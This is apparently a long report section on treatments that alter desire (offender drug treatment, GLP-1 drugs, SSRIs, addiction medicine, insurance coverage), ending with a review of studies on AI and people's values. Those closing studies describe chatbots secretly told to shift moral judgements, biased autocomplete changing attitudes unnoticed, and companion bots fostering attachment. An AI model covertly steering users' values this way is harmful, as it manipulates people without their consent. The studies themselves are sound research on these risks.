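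The treatment is still voluntary. No court or parole board can require it, and a man can stop at any time. But Mahmood said in May 2025 that she was exploring whether to make it compulsory, and a minister repeated this in November, according to Parallel Parliament's *Sexual Offences* (2025). Lammy was still defending the expansion in July 2026, when *Pædofile kastreres* (Madsen, 2026) reported that the authorities had looked at compulsion for the most dangerous offenders. Lammy has since left the post. In Germany and Denmark, offenders take such drugs voluntarily, while Poland makes them mandatory for some offenders.

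Winder and colleagues oppose compulsion. They argue that it would damage the trust on which treatment depends and feed a sense of grievance, which is linked to reoffending. It would also be hard to enforce, because SSRIs are taken as daily tablets and there is no long-acting injection. Nobody has said when a compulsory course would end. They mention a middle way, in which a court orders treatment but the offender has to consent, as already happens with some drug and mental health treatment in England and Wales.

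Other critics say the drugs won't help when an offender is driven more by violence and power than by sexual desire. Mahmood accepted that such men need psychological treatment. Spiked's *The problem with chemically castrating sex offenders* (2025), an opinion piece by a man who says he was wrongly accused, points to wrongful convictions and denies that the treatment can truly be voluntary.

Thomas Douglas and colleagues (2013) defended offering the drugs even when pressure makes the offender's consent invalid. They argued that the offer will often increase his autonomy, by giving him a way out of prison and by freeing him from desires that interfere with his other aims. The argument fits a man who hates his urges, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict hates his craving. The programme includes such men, since some who found relief on an SSRI went on to ask for the stronger drugs. The argument is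 much weaker for a man who doesn't mind his desires and only wants to be released.

The drugs can affect more than desire. Winder and colleagues report that sexual preoccupation sometimes masks an earlier trauma, and that reducing the preoccupation can leave a man more distressed and at greater risk of harming himself. Some men fear that their normal sexual desire will never return after they stop taking the drugs, and there is some evidence of lasting sexual problems after SSRIs. A compulsory scheme would impose those risks on people who had not accepted them.

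### Pressure to take weight-loss drugs

People who refuse semaglutide may lose money, medical care or respect, though nobody is imprisoned for it. The economist John Cawley (2004) estimated that among white American women, weighing 65 pounds more lowered wages by about 9%. A woman in that position might take the drug for the sake of her salary, even if she didn't mind her appetite. Like the man whose family shamed him about his weight, she would be asking for a change she doesn't value in itself.

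US law also lets employers vary what workers pay for health insurance, by up to 30% of the cost of individual cover, depending on whether they meet health targets, which can include weight. Employers must offer another way to qualify for the lower rate, which limits the pressure. So far, employers and insurers have more often frustrated people by refusing to pay for GLP-1 drugs than by pressing people to take them. That could change if the drugs became cheap enough to save employers money.

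Freeman and Emerick are more worried about pressure from doctors. Patients already have to get below a certain body mass index before some operations. Because most diets fail, Freeman and Emerick expect easier access to GLP-1 drugs to make the injections a precondition for more kinds of care. They also quote the bioethicist Jada Wiggleton-Little, who argues that doctors convey "an obligation to not be fat" when they recommend Ozempic to someone with no weight-related illness.

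Their second argument is that if a drug seems to offer an easy way to become thin, doctors may take a patient's refusal as proof that she is irrational. They may then be slower to believe her when she describes a symptom or rates her pain. Users already risk being thought lazy for taking the drugs, so a fat person could lose respect whether she takes them or refuses.

Freeman and Emerick offer a prediction without measurements. Researchers could test it by giving doctors notes that differ only in whether a patient with back pain accepted or declined semaglutide, then asking how much they believe her account of the pain. It also matters why a surgeon sets a weight limit. If losing weight makes the operation safer, the surgeon is giving medical advice, and the patient can ask to see the evidence. Otherwise, the surgeon is using her need for surgery to change her appetite.

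### What the safeguards can and cannot catch

In most of these settings, doctors are supposed to check whether the patient can understand the treatment, see how it applies to her, reason about it and state a choice. This check can identify someone too manic or too ill from withdrawal to decide, but it isn't designed to detect pressure. A prisoner who takes tablets only because he expects the parole board to approve may still reason perfectly well about the treatment.

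A right to stop is more useful against pressure, provided that patients know about it. According to Winder and colleagues, *One a Day Keeps the Prison Away* (Lievesley, Swaby and colleagues, 2024) found that some men in the British programme wrongly believed that their release conditions required the treatment. Others may know they can stop but still hesitate, because parole boards, probation officers and police may worry if they do. Yet about a third of the men had left the programme within six months, which suggests that many feel able to leave, though some may have stopped because they could not get the drugs after release.

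Separating the doctor from whoever decides on punishment is meant to ensure that treatment is chosen for medical reasons. In Britain clinicians prescribe according to clinical need, as another minister told Parliament in 2025, and they treat any fall in reoffending as a welcome secondary effect. Lammy, by contrast, said the purpose was to keep communities safe. The separation can also be physical, but *Adaptation of a standard extended-release naltrexone (XR-NTX) protocol* (Staton, Knudsen and colleagues, 2021) describes a plan to deliver naltrexone at a probation and parole office. This could help people who live far from a clinic, but a patient might reasonably wonder whether whoever gives the injection also reports to someone who can send him back to jail.

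Researchers have rarely compared programmes with and without these safeguards, so there is little direct evidence that any of them works. Studies of compulsory drug treatment give no strong reason to abandon consent. Dan Werb and colleagues (2016) found nine studies that measured outcomes. Two reported benefits, two reported harm, and the other five found no significant effect or gave unclear results.

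Clinics could easily check whether their consent forms protect patients from being pressured into treatment. Someone with no say over release could ask each patient, in private, what he thinks would happen if he stopped the treatment. If a third of the men in a voluntary programme said they would go back to prison, the clinic would know that the forms were not enough.

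## How regulators and payers have handled these treatments

A drug agency has to license a treatment, and somebody has to pay for it, before a clinic can ask anyone for consent. Agencies approve a medicine for a disease and weigh its benefits for that disease against its harms. Payers look mainly at the diagnosis and the cost. Neither normally asks whether patients are glad about how a drug changes their desires. They record those desires as symptoms to relieve or as side effects.

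The nearest thing to an exception is flibanserin, a daily pill for low sexual desire that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved for premenopausal women in 2015. The drug was meant to increase desire, and the trials measured both desire and the number of satisfying sexual events. Women on the drug had between half and one more of these events a month than women on placebo. A doctor can diagnose low desire as a disorder only if it distresses the woman, so she must in effect want to want sex, which is a second-order desire. A woman who is content with little desire doesn't qualify, even if her husband wants her to have more. But the FDA still needed a named disorder before it could approve the pill.

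### From diabetes to drinking

The woman who lost interest in her evening wine was taking a drug that regulators first examined as a diabetes treatment. The FDA approved the first GLP-1 drug in 2005 and semaglutide, as Ozempic, in 2017, both for type 2 diabetes. The makers had to show that the drugs lowered blood sugar. From 2008, after a scare about heart attacks with an older diabetes drug, the FDA also wanted evidence that new ones did not greatly raise the risk of heart disease. Patients on semaglutide ate less, and the European product information for Ozempic lists decreased appetite as a common side effect.

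In 2021 the FDA approved a higher dose of semaglutide for obesity under the name Wegovy, making reduced appetite the means of treatment. Under draft guidance from 2007, a weight-loss drug could meet the standard for effectiveness if people taking it for a year lost at least 5% more of their body weight than people on placebo. In STEP 1, the main semaglutide trial, the average loss was 14.9% on the drug and 2.4% on placebo. The researchers also monitored participants for depression and suicidal thoughts, but had excluded people with recent major depression. The FDA did not require evidence that patients still enjoyed eating or kept up their other interests.

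No such approval covers drinking. American doctors can still prescribe semaglutide for it off-label, because the FDA controls what companies may claim about a drug, not what doctors use it for. The doctor may then be the only person who weighs the evidence. If a company applied for approval, the FDA would probably judge the drug by its effect on drinking rather than craving. Its 2015 draft guidance suggested counting the patients who stopped drinking, or at least stopped drinking heavily. Semaglutide reduced heavy drinking in the *Lancet* trial without ending it, so a drug could help people a good deal and still do poorly on that measure.

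| Use of semaglutide in the US | Who checks | Main test | Place of changed desire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (approved 2017) | FDA | Blood sugar, heart risk | Side effect |
| Obesity (approved 2021) | FDA | Weight lost, physical and psychiatric harms | Means, but not part of the main test |
| Drinking (off-label) | The prescribing doctor | Whatever evidence the doctor knows | Aim |

### Suicidal thoughts and the GLP-1 label

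Regulators had reason to worry about the psychiatric effects of weight-loss drugs. Rimonabant, which European regulators approved in 2006, reduced appetite by blocking the receptors that cannabis activates. In 2007 the FDA's advisers unanimously opposed approving it. In 2008 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) recommended suspending it after concluding that it roughly doubled the risk of psychiatric disorders.

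Partly because of older drugs like this, the FDA put a warning about suicidal thoughts on Wegovy, Saxenda and Zepbound, three GLP-1 products for weight loss. The versions for diabetes carried no such warning, although they contain the same active ingredients (Ozempic, like Wegovy, is semaglutide).

In July 2023 the EMA began a review after Iceland's regulator forwarded three reports, two of suicidal thoughts and one of self-injury. The FDA began an investigation the same month. Reuters searched the FDA's database that year and found 265 reports of suicidal thoughts or behaviour since 2010 in people taking these or similar drugs, according to KSL's *FDA requests removal of suicide warnings from weight-loss drug labels*. Such reports can't show whether the drug was responsible, since some people in any large group will have suicidal thoughts. In April 2024 the EMA's safety committee reviewed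 trials, case reports and studies of health records and concluded that they did not support a causal link.

The FDA (2026) took longer and used more data. It pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients and found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour. It also used insurance claims to compare about 1.16 million people who started a GLP-1 drug for diabetes with 1.08 million who started a different kind of diabetes drug, and found no increase in self-harm. On 13 January 2026 it asked the manufacturers to remove the warning.

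Like the trials that Pierret and colleagues pooled, these data provide little evidence about blunting. Insurance claims could not have recorded that a patient had, without distress, lost interest in an activity such as singing in a choir. The data also covered only people with diabetes and ended in September 2023, before much of the growth in use for weight loss.

The old warning was useful beyond suicide prevention because it told doctors to watch for any unusual change in mood or behaviour, which might have led one to ask about the choir. The FDA still advises patients to report such changes, but it does so in an online safety notice, which is easier to miss than a warning on the label.

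### Antidepressants and the young

The FDA moved faster on antidepressants. In June 2003 British regulators advised doctors not to give the SSRI paroxetine to depressed patients under 18. In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on all antidepressants. In its pooled analysis of 24 trials with more than 4,400 children and adolescents, about 4% of those on a drug and 2% of those on placebo had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, though nobody killed themselves. In 2007 the FDA extended the warning to people aged 18 to 24.

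Researchers still disagree about whether the warning has done more harm than good. Christine Lu and colleagues (2014) found that antidepressant use among American adolescents fell by about a third after the warnings, relative to the earlier trend. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, their measure of suicide attempts, rose by about a fifth, but they found no change in completed suicides. Critics replied that most such poisonings are not suicide attempts and most attempts don't involve these drugs. Glen Spielmans and colleagues (2020) defended the warning, arguing that the trials justified it and that the studies used to blame it for suicides were unreliable. In 2024 Stephen Soumerai and colleagues reviewed the stronger studies and concluded that the warnings had reduced the diagnosis and treatment of depression and increased youth suicides.

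The trials are stronger evidence because they randomly assigned patients to treatment. Studies of the warning compare the years before and after it, when much else was changing in teenagers' lives. Both sides could be right, because a drug may provoke suicidal thoughts in a few patients in the first weeks, and the warning may frighten others away from a drug that would have helped them.

### Lasting loss of sexual desire

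Some people who stop taking an SSRI report that their interest in sex or ability to feel sexual pleasure doesn't come back. Antonei Csoka and a colleague described such cases in 2006. In 2019 the EMA's safety committee recommended a warning that sexual problems can continue after treatment ends. It relied on case reports and published studies, which could not show how often this happens. The US label for fluoxetine had included a note since 2011 that symptoms occasionally persist, but Csoka and others petitioned the FDA in 2018 for stronger warnings across the whole class. In 2024 Csoka sued the agency for failing to answer the petition.

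In Europe, a warning came about 13 years after the early case reports, nearly twice as long as GSK took to warn about gambling on dopamine agonists. One reason may be that depression also reduces sexual interest, so doctors could easily blame the illness. Gambling debts are also easier to measure than a loss of desire. But the risk of a lasting loss is among the most important things a patient could know before consenting, because doctors usually reassure patients that they can stop if they don't like the drug.

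### Medicare and the price agreement

Approval makes a drug legal to sell, but many patients also need an insurer to pay for it. Medicare, the US insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people, is not allowed to cover drugs for weight loss, though it can cover the same drugs for diabetes, heart disease or sleep apnoea. According to KFF's *Medicaid Coverage of and Spending on GLP-1s* (2026), the law on Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, lets states refuse to cover weight-loss drugs and lists them with products for hair growth, cosmetic purposes and fertility. Congress wrote that list long before Wegovy, when it was easier to see weight loss as a matter of appearance.

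In November 2025 the Trump administration agreed on lower prices with Novo Nordisk and Eli Lilly, the two main manufacturers. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Announces Major Developments in Bringing Most-Favored-Nation Pricing* (2025), Wegovy would fall from $1,350 a month to $350 for people buying it through TrumpRx, a government website. Medicare would pay $245, and its members would pay $50. TrumpRx opened in February 2026. KFF Health News' *A New Medicare Option for Weight Loss Drugs* reported that by June the site listed Wegovy injections at $199 to $399, depending on the dose.

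The Medicare part began on 1 July 2026 as a temporary programme called the GLP-1 Bridge, which gets round the legal bar by running outside the normal drug plans. A doctor must certify that the patient met the criteria when treatment started. A body mass index of 35 is enough by itself, and 27 is enough with certain conditions, such as prediabetes. KFF estimates that nearly 4 million people could qualify (Olsen, 2026, *Nearly 4M Medicare beneficiaries could access GLP-1s for weight loss*). About 600,000 signed up in the first two months (Reuters, 2026, *600,000 seniors have signed up for obesity drugs under new Medicare program*). In December, nearly three quarters of older people still had not heard of the programme (LaPointe, 2026, *Most seniors still don't know about Medicare's GLP-1 pilot, survey finds*).

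Payers usually favour treatment for physical illness, but the Bridge, Medicare's GLP-1 discount, does the opposite. A patient who takes Wegovy only to lose weight pays $50 a month, while one who takes it to prevent a heart attack has to use her ordinary drug plan and may pay more. *The Medicare GLP-1 Discount Has One Big Catch* (Fortiér, 2026) describes patients who don't qualify for the discount because they have a condition the drugs are approved to treat.

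The Bridge ends in December 2027, and it is unclear what will follow. The government had planned to move coverage to private insurers under a longer programme called BALANCE, but too few volunteered. KFF's *What to Know About the BALANCE Model for GLP-1s* (2026) puts the cost to Medicare of covering obesity drugs at $25 billion to $35 billion over ten years, which may explain the insurers' reluctance. A patient who started treatment in July to reduce her appetite does not know whether she will be able to afford the drug in 2028.

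### When states stop paying

Some people on Medicaid have already lost coverage of GLP-1 drugs for obesity. Sixteen states paid for them in 2025, but California, New Hampshire, Pennsylvania and South Carolina stopped on 1 January 2026, mostly to save money. California still covers the drugs for diabetes and will consider Wegovy for heart or liver disease and Zepbound for sleep apnoea, according to *California Medicaid ends weight loss drug coverage* in Becker's Payer Issues.

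*Four states end weight loss drug coverage* (Gray, 2026) describes a comparison by Bryant Shuey and colleagues of the four states with ten that kept their coverage. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, prescriptions for the weight-loss versions fell from 2,914 to 421 per 100,000 members in the states that ended coverage, and from 3,006 to 2,758 in the others. This was an 84% fall relative to the states that kept coverage, and Shuey's team estimated that between 175,500 and 526,600 fewer people filled a prescription. Some may have switched to a diabetes version or paid for the drug themselves. Most of the rest will probably regain weight, and if their appetites also return, a state's budget decision will have reversed a change in desire that they had chosen.

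Coverage also affects whether people use the obesity or the diabetes version of a GLP-1 drug. Steinzor (2026), in *Medicaid Obesity GLP-1 Coverage May Offset Some Diabetes-Labeled Use*, compares nine states where Medicaid began covering the obesity versions with 36 where it did not. Prescriptions for the obesity versions rose significantly, but total GLP-1 use rose less, and not by a statistically significant amount. Some patients may already have been taking the diabetes version, so official figures on why people take these drugs may partly reflect what insurers will pay for.

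Massachusetts and Rhode Island were considering cuts to Medicaid coverage of GLP-1 weight loss drugs in April, according to *More states consider dropping GLP-1 weight loss drugs from Medicaid* (States Newsroom, 2026). Indiana, by contrast, joined BALANCE, which went ahead for Medicaid, and expanded coverage in July, according to *Indiana expands access to GLP-1s for Medicaid recipients with obesity* (Thorp, 2026).

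### Rationing in Britain

NHS England covers tirzepatide for obesity. It estimates that 3.4 million people meet the medical criteria but plans to treat about 220,000 of them in the first three years, and the rest may wait up to 12 years. To get the drug through a GP in the first year, patients needed a body mass index of at least 40, or slightly less in some ethnic groups, and at least four of five listed conditions, such as high blood pressure and sleep apnoea. A person distressed by food noise but otherwise healthy would not have qualified.

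Even eligible patients could not always get Mounjaro. Two months after the programme began in June 2025, only 18 of 42 local health bodies confirmed that they were prescribing it as planned, and one had funding for just 21% of its eligible patients, according to BMJ Group's *Less than half of England has access to Mounjaro on the NHS* (2025). By January 2026, one area in five still had no working service, according to IBTimes UK's *NHS Mounjaro Rollout Expands as GPs Offered £3,000 Incentive*.

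The rules require advice on diet and support with changing behaviour for everyone who gets the drug. Those appointments give somebody a regular chance to ask what else has changed. But most British users don't have them on the health service because they pay for the drug privately. More than 1.5 million people do so, according to King's College London's *Obesity treatment risks becoming a two tier system researchers warn*, about seven times the number the health service plans to reach in three years. The main check on most users is therefore whatever their private seller does.

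### Advertising, online sales and copies

British law forbids companies from advertising prescription medicines to the public, and in July 2025 the advertising regulator banned a group of online advertisements for weight-loss injections. The pharmacy regulator also tells online sellers not to prescribe these drugs based on a questionnaire alone. The prescriber must check the answers by talking or writing to the patient, looking at medical records or contacting the patient's doctor. These checks should catch patients who lie about their weight, but the prescriber decides whether to ask patients why they want a smaller appetite.

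American companies can advertise prescription drugs directly to patients, and telehealth firms have sold many people copies of the GLP-1 drugs. Compounding pharmacies, which mix medicines, may copy a commercial drug during a shortage. The FDA declared the tirzepatide shortage over in December 2024 and the semaglutide shortage over in February 2025, and gave the pharmacies until spring 2025 to stop making copies. Many carried on, often by changing the dose or adding a vitamin and calling the result personalised treatment.

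In September 2025 the FDA sent warning letters to dozens of companies that were selling or promoting these products. In 2026 it cited more than two dozen telehealth firms, according to RAPS's *FDA cites companies for CGMP violations*. That year it also warned a major pharmacy for making copies in "inordinate amounts", according to CBS News' *Will an FDA crackdown curb access to cheaper GLP-1 weight-loss drugs?* The agency pursued small sellers too, including a former pharmacist in California who agreed to stop selling unapproved injections online after a formal warning, according to Grabish (2026) in *FDA puts former Rancho Santa Fe pharmacist on notice*.

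Supporters of compounding say that it lowers prices and helps patients who need an unusual version of a drug, according to *'Selling and marketing snake oil'* (Parduhn, 2026). The price argument was stronger when Wegovy cost $1,350 a month than it is now. The FDA has good reasons to act, since it does not check compounded copies for safety or quality before they go on sale, and some patients have measured out doses that were far too large. But its letters concern whether a company may sell a product and whether the company describes it honestly. An advertisement that offers to quiet food noise is selling a change in desire, and the FDA has little reason to object if the drug is approved and the claim is true.

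### Methadone, buprenorphine and brain implants

The rules are much stricter for people with addictions. Americans who take methadone for pain can collect it from an ordinary pharmacy, but those who take it for heroin addiction usually have to get it from a specially certified clinic. For decades, most clinic patients began by going almost every day to swallow their dose in front of a nurse. Since 2024, federal rules have let clinics send patients home with up to a week's supply at the start and up to four weeks' supply after a month, though states and clinics can be stricter.

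Too much methadone stops a person's breathing, and patients may sell what they take home. But in March 2020 the pandemic led the US government to relax its rules on daily visits, which accidentally tested whether the visits were needed. Christopher Jones and colleagues (2022) found that the share of overdose deaths involving methadone fell from 4.5% in 2019 to 3.2% in 2021. Most of that fall probably reflects the rise in fentanyl deaths, but the figures show no sign of the disaster that the old rules were meant to prevent. British patients have long collected methadone from local pharmacies.

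Buprenorphine is a relatively safe opioid, because its effect on breathing levels off as the dose rises. A 2000 law let American doctors prescribe it for addiction from their offices, but only with a special licence that required eight hours of training. Each doctor could at first treat no more than 30 patients. The same doctors could prescribe oxycodone, a more dangerous opioid, to any number of people in pain. Congress abolished the licence in December 2022. Kao-Ping Chua and colleagues (2024) found that more clinicians prescribed buprenorphine afterwards, but the number of patients getting it hardly changed. Stigma, reluctant pharmacies and a shortage of willing doctors may have continued to limit treatment.

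In 2009 the FDA allowed brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder under a humanitarian exemption, which is for devices that treat small numbers of people. The maker has to show that the device is reasonably safe and probably helps, but not prove that it works. The evidence came from 26 patients, whose symptoms fell by 40% on average after a year. Only adults with severe illness who have not improved on at least three SSRIs can have the operation, and a hospital ethics committee has to approve its use. Joseph Fins and colleagues (2011) objected that the exemption let the manufacturer avoid a proper trial. The same kind of implant has full approval for Parkinson's disease, where changes in desire are a side effect.

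### What the controls follow

| Treatment in the US | Change in desire | Danger to the body | Special controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methadone for addiction | Large, intended | High | Certified clinics, limits on doses taken home |
| Methadone for pain | Not intended | High | Ordinary rules for strong opioids |
| Buprenorphine for addiction | Large, intended | Moderate | Special licence until 2022 |
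| GLP-1 drugs for obesity | Often large, intended | Fairly low | None on prescribing, limits on public coverage |
| Dopamine agonists | Occasionally drastic, not intended | Fairly low | Warnings |
| Brain implant for obsessive-compulsive disorder | Large, intended | High | Severe cases only, ethics committee |

Regulators do not restrict treatments according to how much they change desire. If they did, dopamine agonists, which have turned some cautious people into compulsive gamblers, would be among the most restricted drugs in the table. Instead, any doctor can prescribe them. Paroxetine also needs only an ordinary prescription, though it changed patients' personalities more than recovery on placebo did.

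Physical danger explains more, including the surgical safeguards and why buprenorphine has had lighter rules than methadone, though both treat the same patients and the same craving. It can't explain why methadone is harder to get for addiction than for pain, or why doctors needed a special licence to prescribe buprenorphine but not oxycodone. Part of the reason is the risk that patients will sell their medicine, but people in pain can sell theirs too. The most likely remaining explanation is that lawmakers trusted people with addictions less than people in pain.

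How patients are regarded also seems to affect who pays for weight-loss drugs, though not who may prescribe them. Cost probably explains why four states cut coverage when they did, but Medicaid has to cover the same ingredients for diabetes, whatever they cost. A legislature that lists weight-loss drugs with hair-growth products has decided that patients who take these ingredients to lose weight are vain, while those who take them for diabetes are ill.

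A regulator can count the interests people lose on a drug without saying which interests they ought to have. There is still a reasonable case for keeping regulators away from desires, because an agency that judged which ones were worth having could easily enforce its own tastes, and lost interests are harder to count than heart attacks. But suppose a company develops a physically harmless pill that cures insomnia and makes one user in ten indifferent to their friends. If its trials measured only sleep, mood and physical side effects, the FDA could approve the pill without anyone having noticed the indifference.

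## What experiments and usage data show about AI and people's values

A company can release a chatbot to millions of people without first running a trial of its effects on them. So most of the evidence on AI-mediated value change (a change in someone's desires or values caused by using an AI system, whether sought or not) dates from after release. Researchers have run experiments lasting from half an hour to a few weeks, and one company has searched its users' conversations for signs of trouble.

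### A chatbot with instructions to change moral judgements

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, on a scale from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot secretly tried to change the rating, arguing for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, a second chatbot made small talk. Two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight acts again.

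| What the chatbot did | Average rating before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Made small talk (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Because the first rating decided which way the chatbot argued, some of the change could be regression to the mean. Unusually high ratings tend to fall when people rate again, and unusually low ones tend to rise, because chance helped make them extreme. The chatbot always pushed ratings in the direction they would tend to move anyway. The average change after small talk can't rule this out, because it combines high and low ratings, whose changes cancel out.

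Teng and colleagues therefore compared acts with similar starting ratings. Just after the conversation, ratings had moved significantly more when the chatbot argued than when it made small talk, so regression to the mean does not fully explain the immediate effect. But only five minutes had passed, and people could probably remember their earlier rating. Over the next two weeks, the high ratings in the small-talk condition fell significantly, while those the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. The researchers take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but it also means the gap between the two conditions narrowed, and they do not report how much remained.

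Regression to the mean alone could produce a difference at two weeks, even on the study's overall index of persuasion. The index scores a drop in a rating from 8 to 6 as +0.25 if the chatbot had argued for leniency and −0.25 if it had made small talk.

The paper also describes the effect as strengthening over time, based on larger effect sizes at the second measurement. But the two later sets of ratings did not differ significantly. In the leniency condition, the average fell by a further 0.17 points, the same amount as in the small-talk condition.

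Another problem is that the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. Considering an act from several sides for five minutes might make anyone more moderate, even without a persuader. Randomly choosing the direction of persuasion for each act would have separated the two explanations and also controlled for regression to the mean.

The claim that participants were unaware of the influence is even weaker. The researchers inferred it because participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. But people can like a chatbot and still know that it is trying to persuade them. It would have been better to ask participants whether they thought the chatbot had been trying to change their minds.

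The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can immediately shift people's moral judgements, but weaker evidence that the shift lasts. The shift was in judgements of particular acts, which are narrower than the "moral values" in the paper's title. Even people's views on the punishment the wrongdoers deserved changed only slightly and inconsistently.

### A neutral chatbot and value priorities

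In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use than a chatbot with secret instructions to change people's morals. They asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner likes the city they live in now. Each participant advised on three dilemmas. Before writing about the second, 150 of them talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

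After each dilemma, participants filled in a questionnaire about their value priorities, rating from 1 to 6 how much they resembled people with various aims. The main score was a simple difference:

personal focus = average rating of personal values − average rating of social values

The personal values include success, power, pleasure and independence, and the social values include security, tradition and care for others. Someone who averages 4.1 on the personal values and 4.5 on the social ones scores −0.4, which is about where the participants began.

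After the conversations, scores rose by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than in the group that only read. Dividing by the usual spread between people, 0.84 points, gives standardised effects (d) of 0.37 to 0.51, which researchers would call small to medium. Most of the change came from people giving more weight to success and power. They did not report caring much less about others.

The effect had disappeared by the end of the third dilemma, which took about six minutes and nobody discussed with an AI. The differences from the reading group were then between −0.06 and +0.08. The gap closed partly because the reading group's score had drifted up by 0.11 points.

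The cause of the shift is unclear. The conversations took almost four minutes longer than the reading, so extra thinking time may explain some of it. Rahman and colleagues suspect that commercial models lean towards the individualistic priorities common in rich Western countries. That would fit with all three models moving people the same way, but the experiment did not test it. How much people liked the AI did not predict how far they shifted.

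A ten-minute shift in someone's priorities can still matter if they make a decision during it. If a woman accepts a job in another city during a chat with an AI, she will still have to move after her priorities return to normal.

The two studies can both be right about how long an AI's influence lasts, though they seem to disagree. In Hong Kong the participants rated the same eight acts each time, so anyone who remembered a good argument about the manager could use it again. The American participants faced a new dilemma, where the earlier conversation was little help, and answered general questions about their aims. A person can permanently change her mind about one case of nepotism without changing how she ranks success and loyalty. The Hong Kong chatbot was also trying to persuade. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) found that conversations in which GPT-4 argued against conspiracy theories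 reduced belief in them for at least two months, so a specific argument can plausibly have a lasting effect.

### Writing with a biased assistant

An AI assistant can influence people's views without arguing with them. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* describes a 2026 study led by researchers at Cornell University. Participants answered survey questions about issues such as the death penalty, and some saw autocomplete suggestions that the researchers had biased towards one side. The attitudes of those who saw the suggestions moved towards that side, even among people who used none of the suggested text. Most did not notice the bias or the change in their own views. Telling them about the bias, whether before or after, made no difference.

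According to Rahman and colleagues, interactive suggestions moved attitudes more than the same text displayed on its own. Composing an answer with the assistant therefore seems to have an effect beyond the content of its suggestions. *Reactive Writers* (2026) cites evidence that people who write with AI take mental shortcuts. A writer who only has to decide whether to keep a finished sentence may never work out what she would have written herself.

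Warnings sometimes reduce an AI's influence. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of misconceptions about economics when researchers had told them it was politically biased. People who know they are in an argument can look for flaws in the other side, but it is harder to be on guard when an AI's autocomplete suggests the rest of a sentence they are writing.

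The Cornell researchers built the bias into their assistant, so their results apply to commercial products only if those are biased too. *IssueBench* (2025) tested models for such bias with nearly 2.5 million realistic requests for writing help on 212 political issues. On a subset of 20 issues, all the models leaned towards the same side of American politics. The test measured what the models wrote, not its effect on readers, and unintended bias is probably weaker than bias designed for an experiment.

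### Wanting a companion more and liking it less

The distinction between wanting and liking applies to chatbots as well as drugs. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal calculations to make five versions, from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, confided and claimed to have feelings. This let them vary its friendliness as a drug trial varies the dose.

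In the first session, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the formal ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. Yet people became sadder each week about the conversations ending, especially with the friendly versions. At the end of the month, those who had talked to a friendly version were also about 6 points more eager to seek AI companionship in future.

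It looks as if wanting outlasted liking, but sadness about an ending is an imperfect measure of wanting. The sadness rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. The researchers also let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. Forty-four per cent did, but overall participants were no more likely to do so with the friendly versions than with the formal ones.

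Kirk's team classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. This figure alone is weak evidence, because the team sorted people into four groups by whether wanting and liking rose or fell, and random changes would put roughly a quarter of them in each group. The comparison between versions of the AI is better evidence, because people were randomly assigned to them. For every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a formal one, about one more ended up wanting the AI more while liking it less. When the conversations were also about personal matters instead of politics, there was one more for every 11 people.

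People became most attached to a moderately friendly version and less attached to the friendliest, which they seem to have found excessive. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the level of friendliness that produces the most attachment. Over the month, the friendly versions did not reduce loneliness or depression, or improve general wellbeing. They also made people somewhat more likely to believe that AI systems are conscious, a side effect few participants can have expected when they signed up.

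*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a smaller trial that points to less risk. Researchers randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. The two trials are compatible because Kirk's team compared one kind of AI with another. A friendly chatbot may be more habit-forming than a formal one but less so than word games.

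Earlier studies reviewed in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) also had mixed results. In one, over three weeks, people came to like a chatbot less and told it less about themselves. In another, active users became more attached but not more dependent over five weeks. The longest study lasted 12 weeks and had only 28 participants.

Heavy users may fare differently. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a randomised study in which people who spent longer talking to a chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may be a cause of heavy use as well as a result of it.

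### Signs of influence in real conversations

Volunteers in an experiment know that researchers are watching, and most are not in a crisis. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examined ordinary use, in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Software classified and summarised the conversations without showing the researchers the text. Two of the four authors worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

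Researchers looked for conversations with AI that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For instance, a conversation could distort value judgements if the user keeps asking the AI who is right and accepts its verdicts. It may not do so, because the user might have reached the same verdicts anyway. Similarly, a patient who does whatever her doctor recommends is exposed to the doctor's influence, but she is not harmed if the doctor recommends what she would have wanted.

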